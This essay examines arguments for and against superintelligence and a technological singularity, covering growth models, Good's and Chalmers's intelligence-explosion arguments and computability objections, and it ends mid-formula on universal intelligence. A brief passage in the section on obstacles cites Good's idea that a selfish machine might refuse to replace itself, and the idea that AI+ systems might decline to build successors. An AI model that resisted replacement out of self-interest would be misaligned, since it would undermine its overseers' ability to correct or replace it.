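# The arguments for and against superintelligence and a technological singularity

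## What is being claimed when people predict a singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines take over the work of improving machines, and progress becomes so fast that past experience is no guide to what comes next. Predictions of a singularity usually involve two related ideas. A superintelligence is a system far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines that design better machines. The mathematician Alan Turing expressed a similar idea in 1951, when he wrote that machines, once they could think, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI.

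A prediction of a singularity can contain three claims. The most modest is that superintelligence is possible. A stronger one is that progress towards it would speed up as machines did more of the research. The boldest is that nothing would stop this acceleration, so that some quantity such as computing speed would grow to infinity. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept the first and reject the other two.

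### Where the words come from

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/(20 − t) does at t = 20. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

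Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who made the term popular, gave it a narrower meaning. He meant that technology would create something smarter than people, and that people cannot predict what such a thing will do. He thought von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because von Neumann had ordinary technological progress in mind. Vinge first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He first put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so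 together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, we would get a glut of technical riches and no singularity.

Vinge uses a version of the loose sense of the word, in which a singularity is a change so fast and deep that people before it cannot foresee life after it. In the strict sense, a measured quantity becomes infinite in finite time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes both of these from the intelligence explosion, which he takes to be the core of the idea and calls the "singularity". Evidence for a singularity in the loose sense is not yet evidence for one in the strict sense, because ordinary growth could make the future unforeseeable if it carried us past some threshold. Conversely, a curve that runs to infinity can be perfectly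 predictable until shortly before it gets there.

"Superintelligence" has a more settled meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. He also stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Vinge had drawn a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind sped up, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

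That line separates the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion, a rapid rise in computing speed whether or not intelligence rises with it. Chalmers named the speed explosion, but the argument for it goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff observed that the work of a few thousand scientists and engineers had been halving the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that adding an equal number of artificial computer scientists should shorten the halving time to two years. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed the idea in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years of work, as the workers experience time, then once the workers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. Marcus Hutter, a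 computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, developed the distinction between the two explosions further in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. Either explosion could happen without the other, though Chalmers thinks they would work especially well together.

### Three kinds of growth

The differences between kinds of fast growth matter a great deal here, although people often call all of it exponential. Let y be the quantity that is growing (computing power per dollar, say), y₀ its starting value, and dy/dt its rate of change.

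Exponential growth follows

dy/dt = s·y

where s is a constant growth rate. The solution is y = y₀·e^(st), and the doubling time is ln 2 / s. At 5% a year (s = 0.05) that comes to about 13.9 years, whether y is 1 or a million. The curve stays finite at every date. It also has no special point where it "takes off", since every stretch of it looks like every other stretch, magnified.

Hyperbolic growth follows

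dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B above zero.

Here the growth rate is s·y^B, which rises as y rises. Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating gives y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt. The right-hand side shrinks steadily, and when it reaches zero y is infinite. That happens at

t = y₀^(−B)/(sB).

If B = 1, s = 0.05 and y₀ = 1, then y = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which is 2 at year 10, 4 at year 15, 8 at year 17.5 and infinite at year 20. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series. With the same s and y₀, y becomes infinite at year 20/B for any positive B, so B = 0.1 delays the date to year 200. If B = 0, growth is exponential and y never becomes infinite. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as y rises. So a process that fits this equation leads to a strict singularity only if B is positive.

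In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the most famous curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population. Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best value of B was close to 1, and that the fitted population became infinite on the date in his title. As of October 2026, roughly five weeks before that date, the world population is about eight billion.

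Double exponential growth also speeds up, but it never reaches infinity. Here the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

dy/dt = s·e^(gt)·y

with the solution y = y₀·exp[(s/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]. The table compares the three kinds, each starting at 1 with a growth rate of 5% a year. In the double exponential column the growth rate doubles every ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
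|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 8.7 | infinite |
| 40 | 7.4 | about 50,000 | no value |

For the first fifteen years, the last two columns are so close that they would be hard to distinguish using noisy data, so a good fit to past acceleration is weak evidence for a strict singularity. In the double exponential case, the growth rate rises over time because of some outside factor, whereas in the hyperbolic case it rises because y has risen. Anyone who argues for the hyperbolic curve therefore has to identify a feedback loop in which having more of the thing makes it grow proportionally faster. Machines that do computer research would be such a loop.

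Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in finite time, but he did not take that literally. He noted that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stopped being valid before that point. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out endless acceleration, since a finite supply of energy would be enough to stop it. He adds that an accelerating process could still push speed and intelligence towards their physical limits, and that human brains are probably far from those limits. On this reading, the prediction is that growth will follow the hyperbolic curve for long enough to matter before departing from it.

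### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could presumably do the same in turn. Machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote him.

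Good had sketched the idea a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. We could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "explosive" progress in science to follow, by which he meant progress far faster than ever before, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

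Much of the work in Good's argument happens in the definition. If a machine surpasses us at everything, then it surpasses us at designing machines; that much is trivial. What the definition leaves open is whether anyone can build such a machine, and how much better its designs would be. It also compares the machine with a single person, whereas computers come from a large community of people. Solomonoff separated the two cases. His list of milestones includes a machine about as capable as one human in certain fields, then machines with the combined capacity of all computer scientists, then machines with many times that. The doubling of pace that he predicted starts at the middle one of these. A machine that beats every individual researcher might, on its own, add rather little to the efforts of ten thousand of them, unless it is cheap to copy. (Solomonoff expected that it would be, since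 one machine's memory can be transferred to another.)

Good's mechanism also implies little about how far an intelligence explosion would go. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, interprets his idea as a claim more about how the explosion begins than about its extent or later speed. An explosion that carried machines well past human intelligence and then died down would still fit his idea.

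### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic can point to the step where it fails. He uses three labels. AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, each with the proviso "absent defeaters":

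1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he made these allowances generous on purpose. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by the end of the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky predicted 2021 in a 1996 article that he later disowned. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has a few years left. Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 somewhat more likely than not, and would have been surprised to see it by 2040. The missed dates suggest that Good and Yudkowsky judged the timing badly, but they do little to weaken an argument that allows centuries.

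Chalmers's conclusion is meant to hold "absent defeaters." His published paper defines defeaters as things that keep intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. If nobody has the capacity in the first place, the argument fails, and the missing capacity doesn't count as a defeater. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and reviewed it for the IEET, took a defeater to be anything that might get in the way. That reading would reduce the conclusion to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Pigliucci also complained that the three labels had no definitions, which the paper supplies.

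Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, we will be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the imitation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether such a system would be conscious, since a machine that only appeared superintelligent would change the world just as much.

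The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers thinks the method will probably be "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible in this sense, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Nor is copying brains, since a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. But learning algorithms and artificial evolution both look easy to extend, and copied brains running on fast hardware could help find an extendible method. A critic would have to hold that the easy improvements run out just around the human level, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

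The third premise restates Good's reasoning as a proof by induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its designer AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every system can design a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then AI₁ leads to AI₂, AI₂ leads to AI₃, and the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough.

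The prediction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the thesis fails, and a 10% gain is followed by gains of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, each half of the last. Even after infinitely many generations, each smarter than the one before, the total gain would be about 21%, too little for superintelligence. Whether there is an explosion also depends on how intelligence is measured, because explosive growth on one scale can be steady growth on its logarithm. Chalmers answers that the scale has to match our ordinary judgements of how much smarter one thing is than another. That is fair, but the argument needs those judgements to apply far above any mind we have met, where they are vague.

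The induction also leaves open how long each generation takes. If each takes the same time, a fixed 10% gain per generation produces ordinary exponential growth. To support "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than ours. A strict singularity requires generations to come at ever shorter intervals, which the speed explosion provides. If each generation is 10% more intelligent and also twice as fast, and the first takes two years, an infinite number of generations fits into four years.

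Chalmers shows that the argument for a singularity doesn't require a single thing called intelligence, whose existence some people doubt. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming, and a link from that capacity to others that we care about, such as skill at science. He still used the term "intelligence" in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, where he defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

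### Where the argument could fail

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, though it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached it. People might not be intelligent enough to build anything smarter than themselves. Or returns might diminish, as in the 21% example. Of the structural obstacles, Chalmers takes this one most seriously, but he replies that small differences in ability can matter enormously. Turing was not very different from an average person, yet he helped to give us the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is better evidence that improvement would start steeply than that it would stay steep, because it doesn't show whether the hundredth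 improvement is as easy to find as the first.

Correlation obstacles arise if the capacity that explodes is not one we care about. Programs might become vastly better at writing programs but hardly better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly such capacities are linked, but suspects that enough of the links will hold to make an explosion interesting. One of the editors of the volume that carried Good's earlier essay added a note raising the related worry that even a very good machine might need a very long time to make progress on some scientific problems.

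Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Some are situational, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. (Chalmers admits that resource limits are hard to classify, since a lab without enough chips may lack the capacity altogether.) The others concern motivation. People might not want to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or the AI+ systems might decline to build their successors. Good had already raised this last possibility. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

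Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and Hutter agreed that unwillingness was the most likely thing to prevent one. Vinge disagreed, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Chalmers heard much the same from cadets and staff at West Point, who expected that fear of a foreign rival would keep the American government from blocking the research. The disagreement is partly about who has to be unwilling. A single willing builder may be enough if that builder gets there first, but if others do, they may be able to stop the explosion.

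Different kinds of evidence bear on Chalmers's premises. Whether computers can do whatever a brain does matters to the first premise, but only to whether AI is possible, not to when it will arrive. The growth of computing power is relevant to the words "before long" in the same premise. The argument that machines will speed up research once they carry it out is relevant to "soon after" in the other two premises, and diminishing returns are the main threat to that argument. The historical record is less directly relevant. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the human trajectory*, found that the growth rate of the world economy has risen with the economy's size over the long run, which is the pattern of hyperbolic growth. Machine intelligence did not cause that rise, so it cannot confirm any of the premises, but it does bear on whether steady growth should be expected by default.

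## Can a computer do whatever a human brain does?

Chalmers's first premise, that people will build AI, fails if human brains do something that no machine can do. People who think they don't usually argue that a brain's behaviour is computable, meaning that a computer program could in principle produce it. Writers often credit this idea to the Church-Turing thesis, but that name covers several claims, and the one that nearly all logicians accept is much narrower than a claim about brains.

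### What Church and Turing claimed

Turing described his machine in a 1936 paper. The machine has a tape, as long as it needs to be, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or a blank, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. For every combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. To add 1 to a binary number, the head starts at the rightmost digit. Whenever it scans a 1, the machine writes 0 and moves one square to the left. When it scans a 0 or a blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

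A patient programmer could break any modern program down into steps like these. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape holds that machine's table along with the data. That is why a single computer can run any software.

There are tasks that no Turing machine can do. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

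Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each tried to make precise what mathematicians mean by an "effective" method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could carry out without any insight. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Nobody can prove it, because "effective" is an informal notion, but several very different attempts to define the notion picked out exactly the same functions.

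The original thesis is about what a clerk can do by following rules, so it covers recognising a face or having a hunch about a proof only if those consist of following rules. Many writers stretch it further. Kurzweil, for example, presents it in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2* as the claim that human thought can't solve any problem that a Turing machine can't. Copeland complains that philosophers of mind in particular misunderstand the thesis, and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini made a similar complaint in 2007 about arguments that start from the thesis and conclude that the mind is a computer. Both complaints seem correct. The limits of a clerk working by rote don't tell us what a brain can do when it isn't working by rote, so anyone who wants to show that brains are computable has to argue from physics.

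### The physical thesis

The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, proved part of it in 1980. He showed that a device can compute only what a Turing machine can compute if it works in discrete, deterministic steps, with a lower limit on the size of its parts and an upper limit on how fast one part can influence another. This holds even if the device does many things at once.

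The physicist David Deutsch went further in 1985 and proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, since a Turing machine works with discrete symbols and can't perfectly reproduce quantities that vary continuously. But a Turing machine can calculate the probability of each result a quantum computer might give, to any desired accuracy.

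For a brain, that should be enough. Brains are warm and noisy, and a simulation whose errors were smaller than the noise would behave as the original might have. It would not predict what a particular person will say several days later, because small differences grow, but an exact biological duplicate of the person would not predict this either.

The physical thesis is an empirical claim and is less well established than the original thesis. The main evidence for it is that physicists can approximate the known laws governing ordinary matter on a computer, and have found no process that clearly can't be approximated this way. However, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable one, though only if the starting state is far more jagged than those physicists normally deal with.

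A third claim, the extended Church-Turing thesis, is that the simulation is also efficient. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient, or tractable, if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps takes a million. One that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would keep a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second running for about 40,000 years.

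Quantum computers are probably a counterexample to the extended thesis. An ordinary computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers to describe 300 two-state quantum particles in full, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If brains relied on quantum effects on that scale, an ordinary computer could simulate them in principle but not in practice. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that brains almost certainly don't rely on such effects. On his figures, the quantum states would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. Defenders of quantum theories of the mind dispute his assumptions, but most neuroscientists don't use such effects to explain how the brain works.

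### From physics to a program

With the physical thesis in hand, the argument is short:

- The brain is a physical system, and its behaviour results from physical processes inside it and the signals that reach it.
- A computer can simulate any physical process to whatever accuracy is needed.
- So some program, given the same signals, would behave as a brain does.

The program would simulate a whole brain. It would track every neuron and connection, or every molecule if neurons turned out to be too coarse, and apply the laws of physics step by step. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks for this to work, so the simulation is useful as a proof that AI is possible, even to people who expect AI to be built another way.

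Even without the physical thesis, some program that does what a brain does is almost guaranteed to exist. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a big enough table of sensible replies could carry on one side of a conversation. With 30 symbols on the keyboard, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible exchanges of 1,000 characters. Because that number is finite, a table covering them all counts mathematically as a program, although no computer could ever store it. The physical thesis adds that there is a program of manageable size, made up of a description of the brain's parts and the laws they follow.

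Hutter adopts the physical thesis in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, but he remarks that it simplifies his case and is seldom essential to it. It lets him treat people, machines and their surroundings all as software, and ask how an intelligence explosion would look from inside a simulated world as well as from outside. He seldom needs it because an AI does not have to simulate a brain. Chess programs beat grandmasters without copying how grandmasters think. Even if neurons depended on some process that no program can follow, programs might still translate, prove theorems and design chips by other means.

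If critics show that brains are uncomputable, they remove one proof that machine intelligence is possible. To show that it is impossible, they would need to find a task that matters to intelligence and that no program can do by any method.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

One attempt to find something a human brain can do but a computer can't starts from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a program could derive theorems one after another. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that can express basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

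In 1961, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued from this result that minds are not machines. Suppose that my mathematical ability is equivalent to that of some machine, whose output is the theorems of F. I can look at F, construct G and see that G is true, but the machine can't prove G, so I am not that machine. Since this works for any proposed machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

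The flaw is in the claim that I can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows me only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, I need to know that F is consistent, and I would have no way of knowing this for a system complicated enough to match everything I can do in mathematics. Able mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, for example, published axioms for arithmetic that Bertrand Russell then showed to be inconsistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the basic objection to this style of argument in 1960, before Lucas had published. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that Lucas could establish at most that if I am a machine, I can't know which one.

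The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he tried to close the gap. Suppose I know that I am F. Since I trust my own reasoning, I infer that F never proves anything false. I can then add "I am F" to F, construct the Gödel sentence for this enlarged system, and see that it is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, even though it was supposed to contain everything I could work out under that assumption. Penrose concludes that I am not F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from claiming to know that one's own reasoning is always sound, and that anyone who claims this will run into it, whether or not they are a machine. The natural conclusion is that we don't know our own reasoning is always sound.

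Turing anticipated much of this in a 1947 lecture, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits a machine that asserts only what it can prove from a consistent set of axioms, but not one that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them, as mathematicians do.

The argument also matters less in practice than it seems to. Even a sound version would show only that a given machine cannot recognise certain peculiar sentences of arithmetic as true, and research on computers or medicine does not obviously depend on those sentences. Penrose would say that we use non-computable understanding in everything we do, and that mathematics is just where it can be demonstrated. That may be true, but it would need separate evidence.

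### Could the brain use uncomputable physics?

Penrose does not think that the mind is outside physics. According to Guerzhoy (2026) in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose allows that human cognition may be a kind of computation, but one that no Turing machine can perform. That would make the brain what is called a hypercomputer.

Hypercomputers are easy to define on paper, but two of the designs need things that do not seem to exist in nature. The first is a machine that takes one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after that, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by running the program in question and checking whether it had stopped by then, but its steps would have to reach unlimited speed. The second design stores a number with infinitely many digits,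 which encode the answers to uncomputable questions. This requires perfect precision. If noise disturbs the stored quantity by one part in a million, only about 20 binary digits survive.

Penrose suggests that the uncomputable process is the collapse of quantum states caused by gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. There is no accepted theory of quantum gravity, so it is hard to rule out that quantum gravity involves something uncomputable, but nothing in established physics suggests that it does. Tegmark's calculation is evidence that the required quantum states could not last long enough in the brain to matter.

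Nobody could discover that a brain is a hypercomputer just by watching it. However many hard questions a person answered correctly, the list of answers would be finite, and some ordinary program prints exactly that list. Evidence for it would have to come from a well-confirmed physical theory that implied uncomputable processes in brains.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections, quotes Chalmers's reply that if such a theory did turn up, we would have no reason to deny that people could build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. Evolution did it with proteins. I think this reply works as an argument about what is possible. But the artificial system would no longer be a computer in the ordinary sense, so decades of falling prices for ordinary chips would bring it no nearer.

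### Is a simulated storm wet?

The philosopher John Searle raised a different kind of objection in 1980. He wrote that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. His main example is a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows a rulebook for which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Since the man does everything that a computer would do, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

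Philosophers still dispute whether Searle was right about understanding. One common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room. A prediction about superintelligence depends more on what a machine can do than on whether it understands, and Searle's example assumes that the room gives perfect answers.

The storm comparison also works less well for some activities. Simulated rain doesn't wet anything, but a simulated calculation gives the right answer, and a simulated chess player can beat you. If a simulated chemist worked out a recipe for a new drug, a real laboratory could make the drug. Most of the work that matters to an intelligence explosion, such as designing chips and writing programs, is of this kind. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so he can set aside Searle's and Block's objections, though both keep their force as points about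 consciousness.

Some critics think that a lack of understanding would show up in performance. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) concedes that engineers can often build a device to do a task without giving it deep understanding, but holds that understanding matters once people have open-ended dealings with a machine. On this view, artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system with the full range of human abilities), was as far away as ever. This is a forecast about what machines will be able to do, so it has to be judged by how they perform. Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't support it, because the argument assumes that the man in the room answers as well as someone who understands Chinese.

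### Is human-level AI intractable?

A program can exist and still be impossible to find in any reasonable time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) base their argument on this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, but claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by machine learning.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who enjoys ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation s with something a person did in it. She may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is slightly more human-like than chance. In symbols, A has to satisfy

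Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. If humans might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, a margin of one in a million would do. Dr Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

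The proof that this is intractable uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, you are given examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to tell which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the examples, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If it beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. She could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so under the same assumptions her learning method cannot exist.

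Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", with too many errors to contain, however impressive it looks. They also apply the result to parts of the mind, such as language and perception, and deny that engineers could get around it by building the parts separately.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof doesn't match its informal description. The examples are described as coming from human behaviour, but the proof allows them to come from any source, provided that a computer can generate them efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything that a short, efficient program can generate, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. It doesn't show that fast methods fail to learn human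 behaviour.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would also show that computers can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, and a learning method suited to that structure can succeed where a method meant for every conceivable pattern fails.

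One way to repair the proof might be to argue that people sometimes follow procedures whose results look random to an outsider, such as encrypting a message by hand, and that no learner could predict those results. Guerzhoy answers that people usually carry out such procedures on paper, and that a learner who sees the intermediate steps can predict the results much more easily. The learner's examples may even include code for the procedure. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is tractable. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof.

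Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating humans. A superintelligence doesn't have to match what humans do, as Dr Ingenia does. By Dr Ingenia's standard, a program that played much better chess than any human would fail if it chose moves that no human would make.

Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures were intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the standard assumptions about which problems are hard are wrong. This is a good argument against the view that no physical process could feasibly produce a human-level mind. It is less relevant to van Rooij and colleagues' claim about learning from recorded behaviour, since evolution did not work by copying examples of humans.

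The same paper separates three claims that critics of AI often confuse: that a task is uncomputable, that it is computable but takes too long, and that a computer could do it quickly but could not learn how from a feasible amount of data. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) switches between them within a few lines. It describes emotions and intuition as "so far" incomputable, then argues that replicating human cognition would be intractable in any case, and compares the limits of AI to Gödel's theorem. But a task that is uncomputable in Turing's sense will remain so whatever engineers invent, and if human thinking took exponentially many steps, brains could not do it either.

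That last point has led many cognitive scientists to require that a model of a mental ability be one that a mind could run in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) calls this rule the Tractable Cognition Thesis, and Van Rooij herself defended a version of it in 2008. If the rule is right, the program that describes a human mind is fast, and the only difficulty is finding it.

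### Finding the program, paying for it and going beyond it

The thesis that the brain is a physical system does not tell researchers how to write a program that does what a brain does. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, compared with around 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm's neurons in 1986, but decades later researchers were still struggling to turn it into a program that behaves like the worm. A wiring diagram leaves out how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

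Understanding the brain well enough to write a simpler program could be even harder. *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (Herzog, Doerig and Sachse, 2023) argues that under certain conditions nobody could explain a system's high-level behaviour in terms of its parts, even if the system is entirely physical. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) extends the argument to neuroscience's long and mostly disappointing search for reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour. A whole-brain simulation might avoid this barrier by copying the parts without explaining them, but its builders would still have to know which details to copy.

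The thesis also doesn't establish how much computing power the program would need. Simulating the brain's neurons might be feasible even if simulating its molecules is not, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously because they assume different levels of detail.

A faithful simulation of a brain on faster hardware would only be a sped-up copy of the original mind. To get a better mind, someone would have to find a better program, and the computability of the brain does not establish whether one exists. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out any program by hand, including a superintelligent one, but working through a single second of it might take longer than the universe has existed.

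## How far above the human level could a machine go?

If some program does what a human brain does, a better program may exist too. Everyday measures of intelligence are little help in working out how much better it could be. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, so an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning. To find out whether intelligence has a maximum, researchers first need a definition of it that applies to any machine.

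### A measure with a ceiling

The best-known attempt to define intelligence mathematically is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter looked for what experts' definitions of intelligence have in common. They settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula.

An agent π (anything that acts) deals with an environment μ in turns. On each turn the agent does something, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total that the agent can expect. Its universal intelligence is

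Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

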